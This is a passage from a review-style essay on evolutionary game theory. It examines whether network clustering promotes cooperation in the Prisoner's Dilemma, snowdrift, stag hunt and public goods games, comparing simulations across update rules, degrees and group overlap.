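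*Robustness of Cooperation in the Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma on Complex Networks* also connects unequal degrees with cooperation. In that study, cooperation rises smoothly as the networks change from ones with a random spread of degrees to scale-free ones, in which a few hubs have a very large share of the links. The two kinds of network in the 2004 test differ in a similar way.

Hubs may not explain the result, though, because the effect of unequal degrees depends on the update rule, according to the review *Evolutionary game theory* (2009). Under imitate-the-best, the rule used in 2004, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma seems to be highest when degrees are moderately unequal, and lower on scale-free networks. The very unequal degrees of the acquaintance networks may therefore have raised or lowered investment, and the 2004 results do not show which. Kleineberg (2017), in *Metric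 clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks*, found that on networks with both hubs and many triangles, clusters of cooperators can sometimes sustain cooperation better than the hubs can.

Unequal degrees also produce triangles. Hubs have so many links that any two acquaintances of a player are quite likely to include a hub, and therefore to be linked to each other. Davidsen and colleagues estimate that a network with the same degrees as the one with an average of 149, but with otherwise random links, could have a C of up to 0.43, which is about two thirds of the actual value of 0.63 and about 20 times the value for the simple random network. For this reason, Ebel and colleagues call a comparison with the simple random network "flawed" in their second paper. When they measured clustering in a network of physicists who write papers together, they compared it with a random network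 that had the same degrees. The cooperation test also needed a comparison network with the same degrees.

### One game and one update rule

The 2004 test used a single pair of cost and benefit functions. A more generous benefit function would probably raise the critical degree on both kinds of network, but nobody can tell from one pair whether the gap between the two critical degrees would stay as wide.

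The update rule matters at least as much. Iyer (2013), in *Evolutionary Dynamics on Complex Networks*, a thesis supervised by Killingback, compared five versions of the update procedure in the two-strategy Prisoner's Dilemma, using the share of cooperators averaged over the whole range of costs as an index of cooperation. In a fully connected population in which a quarter of each player's encounters were with its own type, the index was between 0.24 and 0.25 for all five. On a scale-free network with an average degree of 4, it ranged from 0.02 to 0.28. The 2004 test also relied on networks with hubs, where the result depends on the update rule.

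In *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks*, Iyer and Killingback (2016) based each player's payoff on one game with a random neighbour, so hubs could not gain an advantage by playing more often. Players copied strategies by pairwise comparison. Cooperation was highest when everyone had the same number of links and lowest on scale-free networks. On every kind of network, cooperation prevailed roughly when its benefit was more than k − 1 times its cost, where k is the average degree.

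If that rule held for the Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma, investment would disappear at an average degree of about 12 on both clustered and random networks. The 2004 results, 150 and 20, are both higher and far apart. This may be because the game was different or because the rule was different, and finding out which would require a test that varies one at a time.

Iyer and Killingback also ran their game on real networks, which shows how much degree matters. Two of these networks link physicists who have written papers together, and they have nearly the same clustering coefficient:

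| Network | Average degree | C | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-energy theory co-authors | 5.3 | 0.64 | appreciable |
| Internet | 5.4 | 0.36 | appreciable |
| Astrophysics co-authors | 23.2 | 0.68 | small |
| Facebook users in New Orleans | 47.5 | 0.27 | small |

Cooperation follows the number of links, not the clustering coefficient. Clustering could still have an effect, since the differences in degree are large enough to hide one. A comparison that does not hold degree constant will mostly measure the effect of degree.

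The same paper varied C from 0 to 0.5 on artificial scale-free networks and found "no appreciable effect" on cooperation. Killingback thus co-authored both the original hypothesis and one of the results that count against its network version. In contrast, *Enhancement of cooperation in highly clustered scale-free networks* (2008), which used networks from the same algorithm, reports more cooperation overall when C is high. This disagreement is a good reason not to rely on a single update rule.

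### What a clean test requires

A clean test compares networks that have the same number of players, in which every player has the same degree, and that differ only in C. One such pair is a random regular graph with eight links per player, which has few triangles, and the eight-neighbour grid, which has many. If triangles sustain investment, it should last on the grid at values of cost and benefit where it disappears on the random regular graph.

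In networks with unequal degrees, a test must keep each player's number of links fixed while changing who is linked to whom. The acquaintance networks show that keeping only the average equal is not enough. Even the same list of degrees is not quite enough, because scale-free networks with identical lists can differ widely in how much they support cooperation (Nath 2021, *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation*). Whether players are linked to others of similar degree can matter too. Iyer and Killingback found more cooperation when they were, and suggest that the players with few links then form a connected group in which cooperators can persist. This problem does not arise in a network where everyone has the same degree.

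Several other things have to stay the same in both networks:

- the game, with its cost and benefit functions
- the update rule, and whether players add up or average their payoffs
- the neighbours that players copy, who should be the ones they play with
- the starting mix of strategies

Kuperman and Risau-Gusman (2011) found in *The topological issues of cooperation* that the outcome depends strongly on the initial composition of the population, so a full test would repeat the comparison for several starting mixes. It would also use more than one update rule and report how much players invest on both networks at the same degree. The 2004 test compared only the degrees at which investment disappeared, and a network where a little investment survives at higher degrees does not necessarily have more investment when players have few neighbours.

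Distance is harder to control because triangles lengthen the paths between players. In a network with eight links per player and no short loops, a player can reach 8 × 7 = 56 others in exactly two steps. On the eight-neighbour grid it can reach only 16, because many of its neighbours' links lead to each other or to the same players further out. Iyer and Killingback suggest that this may be why clustering had no effect in their simulations. Triangles help small groups of cooperators to form, but use up links that would otherwise connect those groups into larger ones.

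Adding triangles to a network with a fixed number of links therefore has two effects that could work against each other, and a test with equal degrees measures their combined effect. Isolating the effect of the triangles themselves also requires networks with long distances and few triangles. The four-neighbour square lattice is one, and the kagome lattice is a close match for it, with the same degree but a clustering coefficient C of 1/3.

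## Does cooperation rise when only clustering is changed?

Cooperation sometimes rises when only clustering changes. Several groups have simulated two-player games on networks with the same degrees but different numbers of triangles. Triangles help cooperators a great deal when players reliably copy their most successful neighbour, and much less when copying is noisier. In the snowdrift game, a milder dilemma, triangles can help defectors instead.

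Most of these simulations use a simple Prisoner's Dilemma. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns T from a cooperator, and every other payoff is 0. T, the temptation to defect, lies between 1 and 2. Each player plays with all its neighbours and adds up the payoffs. In a well-mixed population cooperators die out at any T above 1, so the highest T at which they survive on a network measures how much that network helps them.

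### Four networks with four neighbours each

The kagome lattice has triangles and the square lattice does not, but both contain longer loops, which could also affect cooperation. To separate the effect of triangles from that of longer loops, Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki (2006), in *Cooperation in noisy case*, studied two random networks. One is a random regular graph, which has almost no short loops of any kind. The other consists of triangles joined at random at their corners. Each player belongs to two triangles, as on the kagome lattice, so C is 1/3, but the triangles rarely form short rings.

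Players updated by pairwise comparison. The researchers varied the noise, K, and looked for the highest T at which cooperators survive.

| Network | C | Short loops other than triangles | Highest T for survival as noise vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | 0 | many | falls to 1 |
| Random regular graph | 0 | almost none | falls to 1 |
| Kagome lattice | 1/3 | many | stays above 1 |
| Random network of triangles | 1/3 | almost none | stays above 1, highest of the four |

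On the random regular graph, the highest T at which cooperators survive peaks at a noise level K of about 0.37 and falls back to 1 when the noise is very strong. On the random network of triangles, this threshold is highest without noise and declines steadily as noise increases. Above K of about 0.4, the threshold is higher on the random regular graph than on any of the other three networks, so whether triangles help or hinder cooperation depends on how noisy the copying is.

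The reason is that one new cooperator in a triangle can lead the remaining defector to cooperate too. Suppose three cooperators form a triangle among defectors. Each earns 2. Each also belongs to a second triangle, whose other two members are defectors who earn T. If one of these defectors starts to cooperate, the original cooperator's payoff rises to 3. The remaining defector now has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2T, which is less than 3 if T is below 1.5. It will probably copy the original cooperator, and then all three members of the second triangle cooperate. The process can repeat in the other triangles that the two new cooperators belong to.

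Without triangles, the new cooperator's only cooperating neighbour is the player it copied. The new cooperator earns 1, while each of the three defectors beside it earns T, so it is likely to switch back and the defectors are unlikely to copy it. Cooperation can spread only if players sometimes copy a neighbour who earns less than they do. At K = 0.37, a player copies a neighbour who earns 1 less about 6 percent of the time.

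Longer loops reduce cooperation. When two growing branches of cooperating triangles meet, a defector between them has cooperators on both sides and earns too much to switch to cooperating. This happens often on the kagome lattice, where the triangles form rings of six, and seldom on the random network of triangles. Cooperation also does better on the random regular graph than on the square lattice, which helps explain the finding about such graphs that surprised Doebeli and Hauert.

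### Solid blocks on the lattice, stars on the random graph

The effect of triangles is much larger under imitate-the-best, which involves no noise. Segovia-Martin compared the eight-neighbour lattice, where C is 3/7, with a random regular graph of degree eight, a comparison the 2004 test lacked. Each network had 10,000 players, half of them cooperators at the start. The table gives the share of cooperators after 100 rounds, averaged over 1,000 runs.

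| T | Eight-neighbour lattice | Random regular graph |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 94% | 92% |
| 1.20 | 90% | 50% |
| 1.45 | 88% | 19% |
| 1.60 | 43% | 0.2% |
| 1.70 | 0.02% | 0.4% |

Cooperation starts to fail at a T of about 1.15 on the random graph and about 1.6 on the lattice. The 43 percent cooperation on the lattice at T = 1.60 may be too low, because dozens of cooperator clusters were still growing when the runs stopped.

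The clusters that survive at high T look quite different on the two networks. On the lattice they are solid rectangles at least three players wide. As in the 1999 model, a 3 by 3 block grows if T is below 5/3. Between 5/3 and 8/3 it keeps its size, because its centre earns 8 and the other eight members copy the centre as long as it earns more than the best-placed defector outside, who earns 3T.

On the random graph, the surviving groups of cooperators are mostly stars, in which one cooperator (the hub) has eight cooperating neighbours who are not linked to each other. The hub earns 8. Each of its neighbours earns 1 but keeps cooperating because the hub is its most successful neighbour. A defector next to one of them earns T, which is more than 1, so it has no more successful neighbour to copy. An isolated star therefore cannot grow when T is above 1 or shrink when T is below 8. The second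 most common surviving group is two linked hubs with 14 other cooperators around them.

Blocks of cooperators can recruit defectors, but isolated stars cannot, because recruits to a block have more cooperating neighbours. A defector next to the middle of a 3 by 3 block's side already has three cooperating neighbours to support it if it switches, while a player who joins a star has only the hub.

Distances between players are also longer on the lattice than on the random graph. Roca and colleagues tested whether this matters by reshuffling about 1 percent of the links of an eight-neighbour lattice, without changing anyone's degree. This greatly shortened the distances but left most of the triangles in place. Under all four update rules they tried, cooperation was almost the same as on the intact lattice. Distance is therefore unlikely to explain the lattice's advantage, so triangles and other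 short loops remain as possible explanations.

### Swapping links to change the clustering coefficient

Comparing a lattice with a random graph gives only two values of C. Kuperman and Risau-Gusman also wanted the values in between. They started from a lattice, or from a ring on which each player is linked to its nearest neighbours, and repeated a simple step:

1. Pick two links at random, for example one between Ann and Bob and one between Carl and Dee.
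2. Replace them with links between Ann and Carl and between Bob and Dee, so that everyone keeps the same number of neighbours.
3. Keep the swap if it raises C. Otherwise keep it only with a small fixed probability.

They stopped when C reached its target value. The networks had 1,000 to 10,000 players with four, six or eight neighbours each, and players used imitate-the-best. The payoffs were slightly harsher than in the game above, since a cooperator who met a defector earned 1 − T, a loss.

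When half the players cooperated at the start, the fully ordered networks ended up with more cooperators than the fully random ones. But on all the networks derived from rings, cooperation could fall as C rose. The proposed explanation is the shape of the ring. A group of cooperators on a ring can expand only to the left or the right, and a few rewired links on each side are enough to stop it, so a little rewiring causes an abrupt drop in cooperation. With more rewiring, the group can expand in new directions, and cooperation can recover even though C keeps falling.

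When only 10 percent of players cooperated at the start, however, cooperators died out in some runs, more often on the ordered networks than on the random ones. When they survived, their final share depended on C in much the same way as before. The results were similar when players copied successful neighbours only with some probability.

The explanation is that a cluster can start with fewer cooperators on a random graph than on a lattice. On a random graph, three are often enough. If a cooperator has two cooperating neighbours, any defector nearby probably touches only one of the three, so the cooperator in the middle earns more than the defectors around it, and they copy it. On a lattice where each site has six or eight neighbours, neighbours share neighbours, so some defector always touches two or three members of a group of three. The group disappears, so a cluster there needs four cooperators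 in a square to start.

If 10 percent of players cooperate, the chance that all four sites of a given square hold cooperators is 1 in 10,000. By the authors' formula, a population of 1,000 then contains at least one such square in about 10 percent of runs. If half the players cooperate, the chance is 1 in 16, and nearly every population has one. (The formula somewhat overestimates how often cooperators take over, because a stray cooperator near a square can raise a defector's payoff enough to destroy it.)

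Triangles therefore let defectors exploit several members of a very small cooperator cluster at once, but they also support new recruits when a larger cluster expands. Which effect is stronger depends on the initial number of cooperators, so no single curve relates cooperation to C.

### How much the update rule matters

Roca and colleagues tested how far results like these extend to other payoffs and update rules. They varied both T and S, the payoff to a cooperator who meets a defector, which gave 1,681 games. They ran each game on lattices with four, six and eight neighbours, and on random regular graphs of the same degrees. Each simulation had 10,000 players and lasted up to 10,000 rounds.

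The lattice and the random graph gave similar results with four neighbours, where neither network has triangles, but differed substantially with six and eight, where the lattice has many triangles. This pattern held for every update rule, although the differences were smaller under some rules.

It also explains a contradiction in earlier work. In 2001 Michael Cohen, Rick Riolo and Robert Axelrod found that random networks sustained cooperation as well as lattices did. They concluded that cooperation depended on meeting the same partners repeatedly, which happens on any fixed network. But their lattice had four neighbours per player and therefore no triangles, whereas the 1999 model and its 2004 rerun used lattices with eight.

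In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the benefit of lattices practically disappeared under every update rule except imitate-the-best. *Promotion of cooperation on networks* (2009), by the same authors, repeats this finding. Under imitate-the-best, the boundary of a cooperator cluster advances evenly, so a small payoff advantage along a straight front decides the outcome. Rules that involve chance make the boundary irregular, which removes the advantage.

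Clustering helped more reliably in the stag hunt, where mutual cooperation is the best outcome for both players but cooperating alone is worse than mutual defection. Lattices with triangles increased cooperation under every rule. On such a lattice, a player that switches to cooperation is linked to the neighbour it copied and to some of that neighbour's neighbours, who are probably cooperators too, so it immediately has several partners with whom cooperating gives a higher payoff than defecting.

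These conclusions about the Prisoner's Dilemma come from averaging over all its payoffs, including games in which a cooperator loses as much as 1 to every defector. In the version with S = 0, the most favourable to cooperators, triangles can have an effect under other rules as well. Jeong, Jang and Yu (2019) measured this effect in *Highly Clustered Complex Networks in the Configuration Model*, building random regular graphs one link at a time. With a fixed probability, a new link joined a player to a neighbour's neighbour, closing a triangle. Otherwise it joined two players at random. They compared the resulting network, which had four neighbours per player and a C of 0.20, with an ordinary random regular graph.

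Players copied a random neighbour only if it earned more, with a probability proportional to the difference. Cooperation was only slightly higher on the clustered network. Jeong and colleagues ran the same game on two scale-free networks, one of which also had a C of 0.20. Clustering again raised cooperation a little, and cooperation was much higher on both scale-free networks than on either regular one. These players added up their payoffs, so the gap between scale-free and regular networks might be smaller if they averaged them. Still, the comparison suggests that the very unequal degrees in the 2004 test could have had a larger effect than the triangles.

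The same study offers a possible reason why the benefit is small. Jeong and colleagues marked players as occupied at random and asked what share was needed for the occupied players to form one connected group across the whole network. In a network without triangles where each player has four neighbours, the share is one third, and it rises with C. This fits Iyer and Killingback's suggestion that triangles use up links.

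Clustering had a similarly small effect in a model of upstream reciprocity, in which people who have received help pass it on to someone else. In *Clustering in large networks does not promote upstream reciprocity* (2011), networks with many triangles allowed slightly more cooperation than random regular graphs with nearly the same degrees.

Weak selection reduces the effect further. Roca and colleagues found that the lattice's influence shrank as copying depended less on payoffs. *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information* reports that in two-player games on regular networks under death-birth updating, the benefit-to-cost ratio that cooperation needs depends only on the network's size and degree, so the clustering coefficient C does not affect it.

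### Why clustering can hurt in the snowdrift game

In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift. If at least one of them shovels, both get home, which is worth b to each. Shovelling costs c, which they split if both do it. A driver does best to shovel if the other refuses, earning b − c instead of nothing, but to stay in the car if the other shovels. In a well-mixed population, cooperators and defectors therefore coexist, and the share of cooperators is 1 − c/(2b − c), where c/(2b − c) is called the cost-to-benefit ratio.

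In 2004 Hauert and Doebeli reported in *Spatial structure often inhibits the evolution of cooperation in the snowdrift game* that cooperators on an eight-neighbour lattice were more common than in a mixed population when the cost of cooperating was low, but less common at medium and high costs. This happened even though lattices can keep cooperators from dying out in the harsher Prisoner's Dilemma.

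Players in this game do best by doing the opposite of their partners, so when cooperators form a compact group, the defectors beside them gain more than the cooperators do, and the group breaks up. Hauert (2006), in *Spatial effects in social dilemmas*, describes the clusters that remain as filaments. In one case of his five-player version, about a third of players cooperated on the lattice, while half would cooperate in a well-mixed population.

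This seems to contradict Killingback and Doebeli's 1996 finding that a lattice increased cooperation in the hawk-dove game, which has the same structure as the snowdrift game. Roca and colleagues attribute the difference to the update rule. Killingback and Doebeli used imitate-the-best, while in Hauert and Doebeli's model a player compared itself with one random neighbour. Roca and colleagues reproduced both results by running both rules on the same lattice.

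Hauert and Doebeli compared a lattice with a mixed population, so their result shows the combined effect of few neighbours and triangles. Morita (2015), in *Evolutionary game on networks with high clustering coefficient*, separated the two by swapping links on random regular graphs to raise C without changing the degree. He also derived an approximate formula for the share of cooperators, which agreed well with his simulations. The table gives the formula's results for four neighbours per player under two of his four update rules, birth-death updating (a successful player replaces a random neighbour) and a form of pairwise comparison.

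| Cost-to-benefit ratio | Well-mixed | C = 0 | C = 0.25 | C = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% | 70% | 76% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 30% | 24% | 0% |

Clustering helps whichever strategy is already in the majority. With more triangles in the network, players meet more people who use their own strategy and fewer who use the other, which makes it harder for the two strategies to coexist. According to the formula, only one strategy can persist when the clustering coefficient C is above 2/3.

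Under the other two rules, which include death-birth updating, clustering still favours the majority, but cooperators are the majority more often. With four neighbours and death-birth updating, Morita's formula gives cooperators more than half the population up to a cost-to-benefit ratio of 0.83, compared with 0.5 in the table. This agrees with Hauert's finding that the harm from lattices almost disappears under death-birth updating. He explains that a cooperator and a defector competing for an empty site are usually not neighbours, so the cooperator has not been helping its rival.

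### Networks with the same clustering coefficient can behave differently

Networks with the same degree and the same C can produce different amounts of cooperation, so C is not the whole explanation. In Kuperman and Risau-Gusman's simulations, networks derived from rings had less cooperation than networks derived from lattices at every value of C, except when C was so low that both were almost random. With four neighbours, the square lattice and the random regular graph both have a C of 0, yet the lattice ended with a much larger share of cooperators under imitate-the-best. Vukov and colleagues used noisy pairwise comparison instead and found more cooperation on the random graph.

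Morita put numbers on what C leaves out. He asked what value of C his formula would need in order to match his snowdrift simulations on lattices:

| Lattice | Actual C | C that fits the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Square, four neighbours | 0 | 0.5 |
| Triangular, six neighbours | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Square, eight neighbours | 0.43 | 0.7 |

He attributes the difference to loops of four or more links, which C does not count. On the four-neighbour lattice, these loops have as much effect as a C of 0.5 would have on a random graph. Longer loops can also affect cooperation differently from triangles. In Vukov and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, triangles helped cooperators at low noise and longer loops hurt them.

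C alone therefore explains only part of a network's effect on cooperation, even when degree is fixed. The evidence for clustering is strongest in the Prisoner's Dilemma on lattices with six or eight neighbours, when players imitate the best and enough of them cooperate at the start. The 2004 study used the same update rule, so it tested the hypothesis under favourable conditions. Iyer and Killingback, who found no appreciable effect of clustering in 2016, used pairwise comparison. In the other simulations with that rule, triangles also matter much less unless noise is low.

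## Does clustering matter when the game is played in groups?

Clustering can help cooperators in the public goods game, but the clustering coefficient predicts poorly when it will. Members of a group affect each other's payoffs even if no link connects them, so groups overlap even on a network without triangles. Cooperators usually do better when the groups overlap more. How many groups each player joins, how large the groups are and whom players copy can matter just as much.

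### Groups of four on four lattices

Hauert simulated groups of four at r = 3.4 on lattices with three neighbours, eight neighbours and two lattices in between. With three neighbours, 78 percent of players cooperated, and with eight, 28 percent did. Players with more than three neighbours met a random three of them each time, so the number of groups a player could be in grows quickly with its number of neighbours.

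| Neighbours | C | Possible sets of co-players | Shortest loop | Cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 6 links | 78% |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 links | 65% |
| 6 | 2/5 | 20 | 3 links | 65% |
| 8 | 3/7 | 56 | 3 links | 28% |

Hauert attributes the results to two opposing effects. Drawing co-players at random from a larger neighbourhood acts as noise, which generally favours defectors. Short loops should favour cooperators, because linked players then have neighbours in common. The six-neighbour lattice has more sampling noise than the four-neighbour one but the same share of cooperators, and he suggests that its triangles offset the extra noise. On the eight-neighbour lattice, the noise seems to have the larger effect.

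This is plausible, but the table cannot confirm it, because degree, sampling and triangles all change from row to row. Cooperation falls by more than half between six and eight neighbours although C barely changes, so something other than the triangles has a larger effect.

### Larger groups look worse or better depending on the scale

In their 2003 paper, Hauert and Szabó avoided the random sampling by forming each group from a player and all its k neighbours, so that the group has k + 1 members.

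| Neighbours | Group size (G) | Cooperators survive above r = | Defectors vanish above r = | Survival threshold divided by G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 7 | 2.75 | 3.75 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 9 | 3.265 | 4.725 | 0.36 |

They conclude that group size is the main influence on cooperation and that larger groups make it harder. That is true when measured by r, but the threshold in a well-mixed population also rises with group size, since it equals G. The ratio r/G is the amount a contributor gets back from each unit it puts into a pool, and by this measure the order reverses. Cooperators on the eight-neighbour lattice survive when they get back only 36 percent of a contribution, compared with 48 percent on the four-neighbour lattice.

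Flores and colleagues found the same reversal on a larger set of lattices and argue for comparing networks by r/G. On either scale, the table gives little evidence about the effect of triangles, because C and group size rise together.

### How a shared group links players who are not neighbours

Szolnoki and colleagues looked for the effect of triangles by varying the noise in copying. In the two-player simulations of Vukov and colleagues, cooperators did best with moderate noise on networks without triangles, and without noise on networks with them. One can therefore tell the two kinds of network apart by the noise level at which cooperators do best, without comparing levels of cooperation.

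The researchers ran the public goods game first in pairs and then in full groups of k + 1. In pairs, the square lattice, the three-neighbour honeycomb and a random regular graph with four links per player all responded to noise as networks without triangles should. In full groups, the value of r that cooperators needed on these three networks fell steadily as noise decreased. The triangular lattice showed this pattern in both pairs and groups. Playing in groups therefore made networks with a C of zero respond to noise as if they had triangles.

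On the four-neighbour square lattice, a group consists of a player X and its neighbours N, E, S and W. X is linked to the other four, but they are not linked to each other. All five contribute to the same pool, so N's contribution raises E's payoff by r/5. N and E also both belong to the group centred on the player at the north-east corner, which brings the total to 2r/5. X's contribution also raises E's payoff by 2r/5, through X's group and E's own. E's payoff therefore depends as much on N, to which it has no link, as on X, to which it does. N and S, on opposite sides of X, share only X's group, so each one's contribution raises the other's payoff by only r/5.

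If sharing a group counted as a link, this group would have ten triangles instead of none. The same rule can be applied to a whole network. On the square lattice, each player shares a group with its four neighbours and the eight players two steps away. These 12 players form 66 pairs, 30 of which also share a group, so the clustering coefficient of this hidden network is 30/66, or about 0.45. The other values in the table come from the same calculation.

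| Network | C from links | Players sharing a group with a given player | C if sharing a group counts as a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycomb, three neighbours | 0 | 9 | 0.42 |
| Square, four neighbours | 0 | 12 | 0.45 |
| Kagome | 0.33 | 12 | 0.42 |
| Random regular graph, four links | about 0 | 16 | 0.25 |
| Triangular, six neighbours | 0.40 | 18 | 0.53 |
| Square, eight neighbours | 0.43 | 24 | 0.52 |

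The lattices differ much less in the last column than in the first, and the square lattice overtakes the kagome lattice. (The count is rough, because it treats players who share one group and players who share three as equally close.)

Any player with two neighbours puts them in the same group, so the groups create hidden triangles even in a network that has none. Cooperation on a lattice without triangles is therefore no longer evidence against the hypothesis of Killingback and Doebeli's group. But the claim about networks also becomes hard to test, because no network can serve as a control without hidden triangles. The hidden links only partly replace real ones, since they transmit payoffs but players still copy only their direct neighbours.

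Perc and colleagues conclude in their 2013 review that group play makes the differences between lattices "void". The noise results support a weaker claim, that the survival threshold responds to noise in the same way on every lattice. The threshold itself and the level of cooperation could still differ. The review's case is stronger for very large groups, which link so many players that the local structure of the network hardly matters. In simulations with groups of 301, clusters of cooperators beat defectors even at very low r. But as defectors become rare, their payoffs rise sharply and they invade the clusters again.

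### Two lattices with four neighbours

If the hidden links matter, triangles should help more when each player earns a payoff only from the group it organises, because players then have fewer groups in common. Flores and colleagues ran both this version of the game and the full version, in which players also join their neighbours' groups. Their seven networks included three- and four-dimensional grids, which have six and eight neighbours per player but no triangles.

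In the own-group version, the lattices with triangles supported the most cooperation at a given r/G. The square and kagome lattices give the cleanest comparison because both have four neighbours per player. Cooperation was higher on the kagome lattice, and the difference was largest when players almost never copied a lower earner. In that case, cooperators survived on the kagome lattice from an r/G of about 1/2 upward, while on the square lattice they died out below an r/G of 1, as they would in a mixed population.

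The value of 1/2 follows from the payoffs. A cooperator with d more cooperating neighbours than the defector beside it earns more than that defector if r/G is above 1/(1 + d). When r/G is between 1/2 and 1, one more cooperating neighbour is enough. On the kagome lattice, cooperators at the edge of a patch have this extra neighbour inside the patch often enough for it to grow. On the square lattice, defectors invade patches more often than cooperators spread beyond them.

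In the full version the order flips. At r = 4 and very low noise, cooperators settled at about 54 percent on the square lattice and only 22 percent on the kagome lattice. A player's payoff depends on 25 contributions on either lattice if everyone cooperates, but they come from different places:

| Source of contributions | Square lattice | Kagome lattice |
|---|---|---|
| The player itself | 5 | 5 |
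| Each of the four neighbours | 2 | 3 |
| Players two steps away | 2 each from four, 1 each from four | 1 each from eight |

Two linked players in a triangle share a third group, so a player on the kagome lattice depends heavily on its four neighbours. A player on the square lattice depends just as much on four players it isn't linked to.

This makes a difference when cooperators are few. In the runs that Flores and colleagues started from a single patch of cooperators, cooperation survived more often on the kagome lattice than on the square lattice when the central cooperator had three to five cooperating companions, and less often when it had six to twelve. The chance of survival reached its highest level with four companions on the kagome lattice and with eight on the square lattice, where eight is the number of players whose contributions count twice.

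The same thing happened with random starting populations. When 10 percent of players cooperated at the start, large clusters were unlikely, and cooperation survived on the kagome lattice but not on the square lattice. At 50 percent, the square lattice did better. Kuperman and Risau-Gusman found the opposite pattern in a two-player game under imitate-the-best, where networks with many triangles did worse than random ones when cooperators were rare and better when they were common.

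### Varying how much the groups overlap

Since C does not capture the overlap between groups, a better test varies the overlap directly. Peña and Rochat (2012) did this in *Bipartite Graphs as Models of Population Structures in Evolutionary Multiplayer Games*. They represented the population as a bipartite graph, which here has one kind of node for players and another for groups, with links only between players and the groups they belong to.

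In their comparison, every player belonged to five groups of five. The groups came from a ring, a square lattice or a random regular graph, or the researchers assigned players to them at random. More overlap between groups produced equal or higher cooperation at every value of r they tried. They argue this is because overlapping groups let cooperators find each other more easily and leave them with fewer defecting contacts.

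This is the best evidence in the group game that some form of clustering helps when degree and group size stay fixed. But the overlap brings another change with it. Each player has 20 places to fill, four co-players in each of five groups, and the more the groups overlap, the fewer people fill them:

| Source of the groups | Different co-players |
|---|---|
| Ring, linked to two players on each side | 8 |
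| Square lattice, four neighbours | 12 |
| Random regular graph, four links | 16 |
| Random assignment | 20 |

On the ring, a player meets the same eight people repeatedly. Cooperators may benefit from having the same few partners rather than from how those partners are connected to each other, and this comparison changes both at once.

More clustering also fails to help in some group games, such as the volunteer's dilemma, where one contributor provides the good for its whole group and further contributors add nothing. Peña, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs*, simulated this game with 100 players, death-birth updating and weak selection, and each player earned a payoff from one group only. On rings and lattices with six or more neighbours per player, volunteering needed a higher ratio of benefit to cost than on random regular graphs. The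 ratio needed was even higher than in a well-mixed population, where the threshold for a large population is k + 1, or 7 with six neighbours. The likely reason, as in the snowdrift game, is that a second volunteer in the same neighbourhood bears the cost without adding any benefit.

### Triangles around a hub

The effect of clustering can also be tested on networks in which some players have far more links than others, provided that the degrees stay fixed while C changes. In *Feedback reciprocity mechanism promotes the cooperation of highly clustered scale-free networks*, Rong, Yang and Wang (2010) used an algorithm with an adjustable probability of forming triangles to raise C from 0 to 0.6 on networks of 5,000 players with six neighbours on average. The distribution of degrees and the tendency of similar players to be linked did not change. The 2004 test of the hypothesis lacked this control.

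Each cooperator contributed 1 in total and split it evenly among its groups. Players updated their strategies by pairwise comparison. Cooperators could persist at lower values of r in networks with more triangles.

Rong and colleagues explain this by a feedback between hubs and their neighbours. Suppose that a cooperating hub has 99 neighbours, nine of whom cooperate, that every other player has five neighbours, and that r = 1.8. Each cooperating neighbour splits its contribution among six groups, putting 1/6 into each. Without triangles, it shares two groups with the hub, its own and the hub's. If it is also linked to another of the hub's neighbours, it shares a third, the group which that neighbour organises. If all nine cooperating neighbours have one such link, the hub receives an extra 9 × 1/6 × 1.8/6 = 0.45.

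Defectors benefit from triangles too. A defecting neighbour of the hub that is linked to one of the cooperators gains about 0.10. But the hub gains more, and in this example that decides the outcome:

| | Hub's payoff minus defecting neighbour's payoff |
|---|---|
| Without triangles | −0.26 |
| With triangles | +0.09 |

With triangles, the neighbour is more likely to copy the hub than the other way round. Each new cooperator raises the hub's payoff again, so the process reinforces itself. It needs more than two cooperating neighbours to start, however, because with only two the triangles give the hub no advantage.

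The simulations are consistent with this account. Rong and colleagues started some runs with ten cooperators, made up of the player with the most links and nine of its neighbours that had few links. Cooperation spread faster and reached more of the players with few links on the networks with more triangles.

Peña and Rochat randomly reassigned group memberships in a scale-free network, keeping the number of groups each player joined and the size of each group. This removed much of the overlap between groups, yet cooperation barely changed. Their players could copy anyone they shared a group with, whereas those of Rong and colleagues could copy only direct neighbours. The effect of triangles around hubs may therefore depend on whom players can copy.

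### Hubs as a rival explanation

Hubs can sustain cooperation in the group game without any triangles. According to Perc and colleagues, cooperators on scale-free networks become viable when r is about 0.3 times the average group size, less than half the value they need on lattices. Cooperators can take over a scale-free network completely at values of r where they could not survive on a regular one.

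This effect is large when each cooperator divides a fixed budget among its groups, and much smaller when a cooperator contributes a fixed amount to every group. With a fixed budget of 1, a hub with 99 neighbours puts 0.01 into each of 100 groups, while a player with four neighbours puts 0.2 into each of five. From each group, the hub earns only slightly less than the defectors there, and it collects from 100 pools. Any comparison between a lattice and a network with hubs therefore mixes the effect of clustering with the potentially much larger effect of the hubs.

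Part of the hubs' advantage may come from how modellers construct the groups. If every player organises a group of all its neighbours, a player with many links joins many groups and also organises a large one. In practice, people tend to collaborate in fairly small groups of similar size, according to the review *Networks beyond pairwise interactions* (2020).

*Disentangling Social and Group heterogeneities* (2011) tests whether hubs still help cooperation when groups are realistic. It compares networks where players have very unequal numbers of contacts with networks where the numbers are fairly equal, and gives both the same kind of small groups. The unequal networks lost their advantage, and under some payoffs and update rules the more equal ones had more cooperation. *Networks beyond pairwise interactions* (2020) attributes the original advantage to the combination of unequal players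 and unequal groups, which always occur together when the groups are neighbourhoods.

Peña and Rochat also separated the two kinds of inequality but reached a partly different result. When all groups were the same size and some players joined many more of them than others, cooperation was higher than when everyone joined the same number. Unequal group sizes raised cooperation at low values of r and lowered it at higher ones. The difference may arise because players in these runs were more likely to copy people with whom they shared many groups or small ones, which gave well-connected players more influence.

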